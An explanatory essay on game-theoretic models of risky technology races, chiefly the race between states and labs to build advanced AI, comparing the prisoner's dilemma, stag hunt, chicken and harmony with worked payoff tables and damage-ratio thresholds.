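# Stag Hunts in Risky Technology Races: When Mutual Caution and Mutual Recklessness Are Both Stable

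## Races with a shared danger and the games used to describe them

In a technology race, rivals compete to be first with something valuable, such as a new weapon or a much more capable computer system. Some races carry a shared danger because an accident caused by one careless rival harms everyone, including rivals that took precautions. Precautions take time, so a rival that takes them may lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a handful of simple models for such situations. In some, self-interested rivals end up careful, in others they end up reckless, and in one, the stag hunt, either can happen.

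Worry about a shared danger is older than artificial intelligence (AI). Before the first atomic test, some physicists discussed whether the explosion might destroy the earth's atmosphere. As Katzke and Futerman (2025) recount in *The Manhattan Trap*, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to live under the Nazis than to accept even a small chance of ending everything. Someone who thought Nazi rule equally bad might well have gone ahead, since holding back made a Nazi victory more likely.

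In the simplest model of such a race, two players each choose once whether to be careful or reckless. A careful player goes more slowly to reduce the danger. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, V, unless a catastrophe happens, in which case each player suffers damage D, no matter who caused it. The probability that a technology developed recklessly causes the catastrophe is p. The probability that a reckless player beats a careful one is q, which is above one half because the reckless player goes faster.

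*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two states seeking artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races (the reckless choice) or pauses (the careful one). It may win safely, lose safely and perhaps still enjoy some of the benefits, or suffer a catastrophe that ruins both sides. The model puts the risk from racing at 15 per cent and allows the harm from catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. The second assumption matters most, because a state that fears catastrophe more than defeat has a self-interested reason to hold back.

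A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the rival does. If both players are making best responses to each other, neither can gain by changing alone, and their pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which one they will choose. A choice is *dominant* if it is the best response whatever the rival does, so a player who has one doesn't need to guess what the rival will do.

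### Five games

From one player's side, the race has four outcomes. C stands for careful and R for reckless, with the player's own choice first. In CC both are careful, in RR both are reckless, in RC only the player is reckless, and in CR only the rival is. (Political scientists usually write C for "cooperate" and D for "defect".) How the players rank these outcomes determines which game they are in. The first three rankings in the table come from Oye's (1985) *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on how states cooperate with no government above them. Deadlock and harmony each cover more than one ranking, so the table shows a typical one for each. The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

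| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Best response to a careful rival | Best response to a reckless rival | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | RC > CC > RR > CR | Reckless | Reckless | Both reckless |
| Stag hunt | CC > RC > RR > CR | Careful | Reckless | Both careful, or both reckless |
| Chicken | RC > CC > CR > RR | Reckless | Careful | One careful, one reckless |
| Deadlock | RC > RR > CC > CR | Reckless | Reckless | Both reckless |
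| Harmony | CC > RC > CR > RR | Careful | Careful | Both careful |

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free, while the partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence, and if neither does, both get a light one. Silence corresponds to being careful. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses these payoffs, where the first number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the row:

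| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival careful | Rival reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Reckless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A reckless player gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival is reckless. Recklessness is therefore dominant, so both players get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

In a stag hunt the players like mutual care better than taking advantage of a careful rival. Skyrms's numbers for it are:

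| Stag hunt | Rival careful | Rival reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** (hunt stag) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Reckless** (chase hare) | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now the best response is to do whatever the rival does. Mutual caution and mutual recklessness are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual caution. In Skyrms's version, a reckless player gets 3 whatever the rival does, whereas in Oye's ranking a reckless player gets somewhat more against a careful rival than against a reckless one. Skyrms counts both versions as stag hunts.

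Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head towards each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst result, so each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does.

In deadlock the players prefer the reckless race to mutual care. Oye's example is a pair of superpowers that both like arms racing better than arms control. No agreement can help them, because they have no common interest. A deadlock can become a different game once the payoffs include the danger, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In a single round of that race, two safe players earn 1 each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Over the whole race, prize included, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two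 who are always unsafe can expect 68 each before counting their risk of losing everything. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, they do worse on average than the safe pair.

In a Harmony game, care is the dominant strategy. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, uses the same two men in a rowboat to illustrate Harmony, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the Harmony case, they sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each will row if the other sits idle, because he wants the dinner, and will row if the other rows, because he wants it sooner. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If they have their two pairs of oars back but no dinner is waiting, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

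Rivals' behaviour is therefore a poor guide to which game they are playing. Two reckless rivals could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to act on a common interest.

### From Rousseau's hunters to Jervis's states

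The stag hunt comes from a single sentence in Rousseau's *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*. Rousseau imagines how people lived before there were governments and describes men who join together to hunt a deer. Each can see that the hunt depends on him staying at his post. But if a hare runs within reach of one of them, he chases it and hardly cares that his companions lose their prey. Rousseau's hunters fail because they barely think about tomorrow, not because they mistrust each other.

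To turn the story into a game, Skyrms has to add three assumptions that Rousseau left out: a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on what the others do, nobody can catch a deer alone, and a share of the deer is worth much more than a hare. Under these assumptions, even a hunter with perfect foresight may leave his post because he suspects that someone else is about to leave.

That suspicion interested students of war. Kenneth Waltz borrowed the parable in 1959 to illustrate why states without a common government fail to realise their shared interests (Oye objects that Rousseau had meant it to show that early people could sometimes cooperate). Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, then ranked the outcomes for an arms race. The best outcome is that everyone disarms, which corresponds to catching the stag. The second best is keeping one's arms while others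 give theirs up, the third is an arms race with a high risk of war, and the worst is being disarmed among armed neighbours. Although every state has the same first choice, they may still fail to reach it because one of them misjudges the situation, lacks self-control or doubts a third party. If that state voices its doubt, the others have more reason to expect a defection, and so more reason to defect.

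Jervis thought states would find it harder to cooperate than the hunters do, because governments cannot bind their successors and because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The second problem is the "security dilemma" of the title. For example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but it could also use that navy to threaten German colonies and trade.

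In a footnote, Jervis describes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. The comparison favoured building. The memorandum left out the case in which neither builds, and Jervis remarks that this strongly biased the analysis. Leaving out CC removes the difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because both games rank the other three outcomes in the same order: RC, then RR, then CR.

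### Enforcement and assurance

Suppose two rivals agree to be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by breaking the agreement, whether or not the other keeps it. The agreement therefore needs *enforcement*, meaning penalties or something else that outweighs the gain from recklessness. In a stag hunt, neither rival wants to break an agreement the other is keeping, but each needs *assurance*, a good enough reason to believe the other will keep it.

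The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the "isolation paradox" from the "assurance problem" in 1967, in work on how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates the distinction in terms of best responses. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the assurance problem, cooperating is the best response if and only if all the others cooperate.

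How confident a player must be in the rival's caution depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a careful player gets 4 if the rival is also careful and nothing otherwise, while a reckless player gets 3 either way. A player should therefore be careful only if the rival is at least 75 per cent likely to be careful too. At even odds, recklessness (hunting hare) is the better choice, so game theorists call it risk-dominant. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Even ten hunters may be too many. If the hunt needs all of them, and a hunter thinks each of the other nine is independently 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all nine stay is about 63 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent needed under Skyrms's payoffs.

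Katzke and Futerman give an example in which expectations alone determine whether a country builds superintelligence. The United States believes that if it builds one, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. So it builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5 per cent instead, and considered only these two dangers, it would hold back, even though it valued every outcome the same as before.

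Promises also work differently in the two games. In a stag hunt, a rival that promises to be careful if the other is careful has no motive to break the promise once the other does its part, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still gain by breaking it. Even in a stag hunt, a promise may not reveal what a rival intends. On Jervis's ranking, a state that plans to stay armed still gains if others disarm, so it too would promise to disarm.

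Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes enforce caution without a court or an inspectorate, by punishing each other's recklessness. Skyrms works through a case in which this turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above has a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one, and players have only two plans: always be reckless, or begin carefully and turn reckless for good once the rival has been reckless. Two players with the second plan, the retaliators, expect 7.5 each. When a reckless player meets a retaliator, the reckless player expects 7 and the retaliator 4. Two reckless players expect 5 each. These payoffs have the ranking of a stag hunt. The threat of retaliation has removed the temptation to cheat, but each player must still believe that the other is a retaliator. A race that ends in one decisive victory, or in a catastrophe, may offer no later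 round in which to retaliate.

Discussions of the AI race often overlook the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In July 2026 Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework capable of slowing AI development. Axios called the labs' position the classic prisoner's dilemma because a joint slowdown could make AI safer, but a lab or country that held back alone could lose to its rivals. That reasoning fits a stag hunt equally well, since in both games mutual caution is better than mutual recklessness and a player who is cautious alone loses out. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a lab prefer racing ahead even when its rivals are careful, which Axios does not claim. Katzke and Futerman, Roussel and colleagues, and *Against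 racing to AGI* (2025), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, all dispute the prisoner's dilemma label, arguing that the dangers of racing can outweigh what a player gains by it.

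## How large the damage must be for both outcomes to be stable

Whether the dangers of racing outweigh the gains depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much a player gains by going faster. A one-shot game, in which each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice, is enough to show how these quantities determine whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

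### A worked example

The simple race described above needs a few more rules. Players that make the same choice have equal chances of winning, a careful winner never causes a catastrophe, and a player that loses a race which ends safely gets nothing. As before, V is the prize, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe, p is the probability that a reckless winner causes one, and q is the probability that a reckless player beats a careful one. One player's average payoffs are:

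| Own choice | Rival careful | Rival reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | V/2 | (1−q)V − qpD |
| **Reckless** | q[(1−p)V − pD] | (1−p)V/2 − pD |

The top right cell, where a careful player faces a reckless rival, is the least obvious. The careful player wins with probability 1−q, in which case it gets the prize and there is no catastrophe. Otherwise the rival wins, and with probability p it causes a catastrophe that ruins them both.

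Suppose that q is 0.9 and p is 0.2. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real race.

If the rival is careful, a careful player has a 50 per cent chance of the prize and no risk of catastrophe. A reckless player wins 90 per cent of the time, but a fifth of those wins end in catastrophe, which leaves a 72 per cent chance of the prize and an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. Recklessness therefore adds 22 percentage points to the chance of the prize and 18 to the chance of catastrophe. Being careful is a best response to a careful rival when the damage exceeds the *lower threshold* of 22/18, or about 1.22, times the value of the prize.

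If the rival is reckless, a careful player has a 10 per cent chance of the prize and an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the player is reckless too, those chances become 40 per cent and 20 per cent. Recklessness therefore adds 30 percentage points to the chance of the prize and only 2 to the chance of catastrophe. It remains a best response to a reckless rival until the damage exceeds 15 times the prize, which is the *upper threshold*.

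Only the size of the damage relative to the prize matters here, so it is convenient to work with the *damage ratio*, d = D/V. In general the thresholds are:

- Lower threshold: d = [q(1−p) − 1/2] / (qp)
- Upper threshold: d = [(1−p)/2 − (1−q)] / [p(1−q)]

In both formulas, the numerator is how much recklessness raises the chance of winning the prize, and the denominator is how much it raises the chance of catastrophe. Mutual caution and mutual recklessness are both equilibria when the damage ratio lies between the two thresholds, a range called the *coexistence region*.

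With the prize set at 100, the payoffs at three damage ratios are:

| Damage ratio | Own choice | Rival careful | Rival reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | Careful | 50 | −8 |
| | Reckless | 54 | 20 |
| d = 5 | Careful | 50 | −80 |
| | Reckless | −18 | −60 |
| d = 20 | Careful | 50 | −350 |
| | Reckless | −288 | −360 |

When the damage equals the prize, mutual caution is unstable because either player can get 54 instead of 50 by turning reckless. A player facing a reckless rival also does better by being reckless, getting 20 instead of −8, so recklessness is dominant. Both players end up with 20 when they could have had 50, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

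When the damage is five times the prize, the race is a stag hunt because mutual caution and mutual recklessness are both stable. If a player abandons mutual caution, its expected payoff falls from 50 to −18, because a 72 per cent chance of the prize adds 72 and an 18 per cent chance of losing 500 subtracts 90. Mutual recklessness leaves each player with −60, which is worse than no race, but a player that turned careful alone would drop to −80. It would give up most of its chance of winning, while the rival would still expose both players to nearly the same risk.

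When the damage is twenty times the prize, mutual recklessness is no longer stable. A player that turns careful alone gives up 30 points of expected prize but removes 2 points of catastrophe risk, which are now worth 40. Being careful is the best response whatever the rival does, so the game is Harmony. The margin against a reckless rival is small, though, with a payoff of −350 for being careful and −360 for being reckless. If q were 0.93 instead of 0.9, recklessness would again be the best response to a reckless rival.

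The race cannot become a deadlock at any positive level of damage, because two reckless players have the same even odds of winning as two careful ones but also face the danger, so they always do worse. It cannot become chicken either. As the damage grows, the race can only move from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt to harmony, though it may skip the early stages when speed brings little advantage.

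The thresholds move a good deal when the other two quantities change:

| Speed advantage (q) | Catastrophe probability (p) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.47 | 195 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 7.9 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | none | 3 |

A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds, and the upper one far more, because a careful player that almost never beats a reckless rival can do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The last row has no lower threshold because a reckless player facing a careful rival wins the prize safely only 45 per cent of the time. That player would do better to be careful even if a catastrophe did no damage beyond the loss of the prize.

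Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe can prevent mutual caution from being an equilibrium. Suppose two rivals agree that a catastrophe would do damage worth five times the prize, but one puts its probability at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The first would stay careful as long as the other did, but the second would race against a careful rival. Mutual caution therefore isn't an equilibrium, however well each understands the other.

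### When one rival is ahead

Roussel and colleagues model a more general version of this game, a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and how uncertain the technology is, and racing raises that chance. If the states are level and the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are the same as in the worked example. With their 15 per cent risk from racing and their lower setting for uncertainty, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

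Doubling the uncertainty lowers both thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because luck then decides more races and speed decides fewer. Making defeat less bad also lowers them. If the loser of a safe race gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the thresholds at the original level of uncertainty are about 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race. Trust is the stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. The fourth world, Subversion, can occur only when one state is ahead, and in it the front-runner pauses while the laggard races.

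Suppose the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the races in which both states behave alike. Under the paper's formulas, it pauses whatever the laggard does once the damage exceeds about 1.4 times the prize, because it will probably win anyway and racing mostly adds danger. The laggard has little chance unless it hurries, so it keeps racing against a pausing front-runner until the damage reaches about 3.6 times the prize. Between those figures, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, both pause. There is no damage ratio at which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.

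The same formulas imply that no level of damage makes both outcomes stable once the front-runner would win more than about 79 per cent of such races. In this model, a stag hunt therefore requires a fairly close race. This fits poorly with the expectation that a clear lead makes the laggard cautious, although it makes the leader's caution easier to explain.

### A race that somebody always wins

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a careful "baseline" strategy and a reckless "accelerated" one, which gives less priority to reducing risk. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates,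 the baseline country develops it with probability x, which is below one half and corresponds to 1−q in the worked example.

If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. One country's average payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival baseline | Rival accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | (A+B)/2 | xA + (1−x)B − c |
| **Accelerated** | (1−x)A + xB − c | (A+B)/2 − c |

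Against a baseline rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5−x, and being first instead of second is worth A−B, so the gain from accelerating is (0.5−x)(A−B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ranked as in a stag hunt.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.1, so the gain is 32. If c is 20, a country facing a baseline rival gets 72 by accelerating and 60 by holding back, so it accelerates. If c is 50, it gets only 42 by accelerating, so it holds back as long as its rival does.

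If the rival accelerates, the size of the damage, c, does not affect the country's choice. When c is 50, the country gets 10 by accelerating and −22 by holding back. When c is 1,000, it gets −940 by accelerating and −972 by holding back. Accelerating is better by 32 in both cases because the country suffers the damage whatever it does. It suffers the damage even if it holds back and wins, whereas in the worked example a careful winner prevents the catastrophe.

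In an appendix to the report, Abraham and colleagues consider when mutual caution would be the only equilibrium. The damage would have to be large and the odds would have to favour the slower country, which they regard as a reversal of the usual dynamic. Second-mover advantage, where the country that comes second gets more than the first, would also remove the reason to hurry. They list it among the possibilities their main model leaves out.

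The report's title names only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the global risks and have ways to coordinate, but the model contains no estimate of c, A or B that would establish this. It shows what follows if leaders believe that the advantage of being first exceeds the risk. It also assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the two. (A repeated version adds the returns that countries earn before anyone reaches AGI.)

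The model is also hard to apply to extinction because it subtracts c from the winner's payoff but leaves the prize, A, intact. If a catastrophe would destroy the prize too, the model understates the case for caution. If B is zero, c is a 20 per cent chance of damage D, and x is 0.1, the model becomes a stag hunt when the damage reaches twice the prize, compared with 1.22 times the prize in the worked example.

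### A race that both sides can call off

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, allows both sides to build nothing. It is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that superintelligence can't be controlled the way nuclear weapons are. Ash wrote that a country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but if the fears about AI are right, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that refrains from building one therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

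The post separates the decision to build nuclear weapons from the decision to use them. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, since a country gains by arming whether or not its rival does, but using them can be a stag hunt. In the post's example, both countries get 0 if neither strikes, and a country that strikes alone gets −2 because the other retaliates. If the rival is going to strike, striking too gives −4 instead of −5, because it weakens the attack. The post argues that the AI race is structured like the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though building and using the technology are the same act.

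Its model of the race has two choices, pausing (careful) and building (reckless). If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. If only one builds, it is certain to get there first. With probability p it loses control and both sides suffer doom, which costs each of them D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel on average and only the danger is left:

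| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1−p)W − pD |
| **Build** | (1−p)W − pD | −pD |

If the rival pauses, building is better than pausing when (1−p)W is greater than pD, which is true when p is below W/(W+D). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, it is 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

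The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose the race. Whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a player should do when its rival pauses, and a player whose rival has paused can't lose. It either builds alone, and wins or causes doom, or it pauses too and nobody builds. The odds when both sides build don't matter either, because that case arises only when the rival doesn't pause. The post concludes that fear of losing, which is central to Ash's argument, can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It can still make pausing while the rival builds worse, so a player may need more confidence in its rival before it pauses.

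This result depends on caution meaning that both sides stop racing. In the worked example, careful players keep racing at a slower pace, and one of them will lose. If losing a safe race is as bad for a player as winning it is good, the lower threshold rises from 1.22 to about 3.4, because even a player with a careful rival can still lose. The upper threshold rises from 15 to 31. Under an agreement to go slowly, unlike an agreement to stop, players therefore have reason to fear defeat even while everyone keeps the agreement.

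An agreement to stop has the opposite weakness. The party that breaks it takes the whole prize without competition, whereas a party that breaks an agreement to go slowly only improves its odds in a race it might have won anyway. In the post's model, with a 20 per cent chance of doom, mutual caution is stable only if the damage is at least four times the prize. The worked example requires less damage than that, even when losing is as bad as winning is good. The choice between slowing and stopping therefore affects the temptation to cheat as well as the safety of the technology.

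### How large is the prize?

All of these results depend on how large the damage is compared with the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats damage nine times the size of the prize as a conservative estimate, since doom means that people completely lose control of the future and probably die out. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 per cent or more. If they also accept that ratio, they should regard an agreement as possible in principle.

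A commenter on the post objected that the value of winning might match or exceed the harm of doom. Doom would kill everyone, but the winner might get to use the resources of the reachable universe according to its own values. The commenter at first thought this irrelevant because real leaders don't reason that way, but then offered a more personal version. On that version, getting superintelligence quickly could let someone in power today live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

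The author replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, don't take life extension into account, though heads of AI companies might. The commenter thought decision-makers would start to do so at about the time they started taking extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. That seems fair, and counting life extension would matter a great deal because it enlarges the prize. The switch comes at 50 per cent if the prize is as large as the damage, as Ash said, but at 80 per cent if the prize is four times as large.

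*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), gives the objection a more systematic basis. It considers only the interests of people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because those people will die anyway if nothing changes.

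This objection challenges the post's assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds. A pause that lasts for the rest of a leader's life would count as a loss, which would make building alone look better. The objection weakens the worked example less, because careful players there still develop the technology and share the chance of the prize. In that case, the objection would have to be that people would die because of the delay, which depends on how long it lasts.

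The commenter also suggested that losing might not be so bad, because a human rival who controlled superintelligence would probably share many of one's values. The author answered that this doesn't change the probability of doom at which the game switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, but when doom is very unlikely it can create a deadlock, in which both sides prefer an open race to a mutual pause. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is half as bad as winning is good. Then the game is a deadlock when the probability of doom is below about 2.7 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma from there up to 10 per cent, and a stag hunt above that.

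*The Manhattan Trap* relies on a large gap between prize and damage without stating how large. Katzke and Futerman argue that if building superintelligence carries a non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or political breakdown at home, the United States and China would both prefer that nobody built it, and each would hold off if it trusted the other to do the same. But a state can still want to race against a careful rival when the risk is far from negligible. In the worked example, it does when the damage equals the prize and p is 20 per cent.

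In Katzke and Futerman's example, domination by China is no better than extinction. If being dominated is as bad as doom, and dominating others is as good as doom is bad, the post's formula puts the switch at 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman can answer that states mainly want to survive, and so value dominating others much less than they fear being dominated. If winning is a tenth as good as doom is bad, the switch falls to about 9 per cent. Their conclusion therefore depends on states being defensive as well as afraid.

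### Why a reckless pair may stay reckless

In the LessWrong model, as in the RAND model, greater damage can make mutual caution stable but cannot make mutual recklessness unstable. A builder facing another builder expects a payoff of −pD. A player that pauses instead faces the same danger and also expects to lose the race, so it does worse unless doom is certain. The danger is the same because *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so only the winner's success in controlling its system matters.

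*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result for a race in which players choose when to deploy AGI. The expected loss from ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions. The threshold for deployment therefore doesn't depend on how bad the ruin would be.

An older version of the LessWrong argument does have a point at which mutual recklessness stops being stable. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace, two players each have ten units to lose, and building AI uses up one. If anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. If they survive, a player that built alone takes the other's ten units. When the chance of doom is 50 per cent, each player should do whatever the other does. If the other holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back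 and −1 by building. If the other builds, a player gets −10 by holding back and −6 by building.

With these payoffs, both outcomes are stable when the chance of doom is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, it is no longer worth spending one unit to protect ten that will probably be destroyed anyway. This upper limit comes from the cost of building. If doom meant losing a thousand units instead of ten, mutual recklessness would still be stable up to 90 per cent, because holding back alone would do nothing to prevent doom. Grace says the numbers are made up and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as paying for the research.

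Small changes to the published models can restore an upper threshold on the damage. Abraham and colleagues note that their game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. With the RAND payoffs used above, holding back against an accelerating rival would be better than accelerating once the second country's recklessness added more than 32 to the shared damage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* made a similar concession in a reply to another comment, saying that mutual pausing would be the only equilibrium if the loser's AI could also cause doom and the probability of losing control were high enough.

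## When one side's caution encourages the other's

A rival's caution can make a player's own caution more or less worthwhile. In the worked example, with a prize of 100 and damage of 500, a player gains 68 by being careful instead of reckless if the rival is careful, but loses 20 if the rival is reckless. Economists call choices like these *strategic complements*, because an increase in one player's caution makes an increase in the other's more worthwhile. Choices are *strategic substitutes* when an increase in one makes an increase in the other less worthwhile. Both terms come from the study of competing firms. Price cuts are complements if one firm's cut makes it best for its competitor to cut too, and outputs are substitutes if one firm's increase makes it best for its competitor to produce less.

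A race between two identical players can have both a careful and a reckless equilibrium only if caution is a strategic complement. For both to be stable, caution must be the better choice against a careful rival but not against a reckless one, so a player must gain more, or lose less, from caution when the rival is careful. But complementarity doesn't guarantee both equilibria. In the worked example, caution is a complement at every damage ratio, but when the damage equals the prize, caution lowers a player's payoff by 4 against a careful rival and by 28 against a reckless one, so neither player chooses it. When the damage is twenty times the prize, caution is the better choice against either kind of rival.

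In general, the gain from caution is larger against a careful rival by

p(q − 1/2)(V + 2D).

With a prize of 100 and damage of 500, this is 0.08 × 1,100, or 88, the difference between a gain of 68 and a loss of 20. It is positive whenever recklessness increases both danger and speed.

Most of the 88 comes from the danger. A player's own care lowers the risk by 18 percentage points against a careful rival but by only 2 against a reckless one, because a reckless rival has already put the future at risk. With damage of 500, that 16-point difference is worth 80. The other 8 comes from the prize. A reckless player loses a fifth of its wins to catastrophe, and it has more wins to lose against a careful rival.

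### Whose recklessness creates the danger

The worked example assumes that only the winner's conduct matters. Other technologies may not work like that, and the game changes if they don't.

Suppose one reckless player creates the full 20 per cent risk, whether or not it wins. Two laboratories racing to develop a vaccine from a dangerous virus might be in this position, since the virus can escape from the slower one. A player facing a reckless rival then gains no safety from its own caution and gives up most of its chance of winning. Mutual recklessness is therefore stable however large the damage is, as in the RAND and LessWrong models. Mutual caution is also stable once the damage exceeds 1.1 times the prize.

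Now suppose that a careful player can always contain whatever a reckless one releases, so a catastrophe happens only if both are reckless. A player with a careful rival can then be reckless without risking a catastrophe, and wins 90 per cent of the time by doing so. Caution is now a substitute, meaning that it helps a player most when the rival is reckless. Above a damage ratio of 1.5, the game is chicken, where each player wants the other to be the careful one.

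In the table, q stays at 0.9 and p at 0.2. The two middle columns show the gain from being careful when the prize is 100 and the damage is 500.

| Catastrophe is possible if | Gain against a careful rival | Gain against a reckless rival | Game as the damage ratio rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner was reckless | 68 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma up to 1.22, stag hunt up to 15, then harmony |
| Either player was reckless | 78 | −32 | Prisoner's dilemma up to 1.1, then stag hunt |
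| Both players were reckless | −40 | 70 | Prisoner's dilemma up to 1.5, then chicken |

The same test works for every row. It compares how much the danger rises when one of two careful players turns reckless with how much it rises when the other follows. Caution is a complement if the first rise is larger. In the worked example, the danger rises by 18 percentage points and then by 2. If it rose by 10 points each time, caution would be neither a complement nor a substitute, and the race would have a single switching point, with both players reckless below a damage ratio of 3.1 and careful above it.

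So people who agree about the size of the danger can still disagree about whether the race is a stag hunt or a game of chicken. If the first superintelligence would prevent all later ones, the danger comes almost entirely from the winner, which makes a stag hunt possible. The race may instead be a game of chicken if a careful lab's systems would protect the world from a careless lab's.

The chance to learn from a rival's mistakes can also make caution a substitute. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. Firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense, so too few enter the market. But the advantage of moving first can produce the more familiar race to the bottom, in which firms deploy too early.

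### Care on a sliding scale

Rivals usually have more than two options. They can test a system for a week or a year, and spend a little or a lot on safety research. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out when such choices lead to more than one equilibrium. They wanted to explain how an economy can get stuck at low activity when everyone would prefer more, but their argument applies to any identical players who each choose how much of something to do.

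A graph can show the rival's level of care along the bottom and a player's best response up the side, both from 0 to 10. Where the best-response curve crosses the diagonal, a level of care is the best response to itself, so two identical players can both settle there. Suppose the best response to a rival at 0 is 1, to a rival at 4 is 3, to a rival at 6 is 7, and to a rival at 10 is 9, with straight lines in between. This curve crosses the diagonal at 2, 5 and 8.

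The crossing at 5 is an unstable equilibrium. If both players drop to 4.6, the best response is 4.2, then 3.4, then 2.7, and they end up close to 2. If they start at 5.4, they climb towards 8. On this sliding scale, 2 corresponds to mutual recklessness and 8 to mutual caution.

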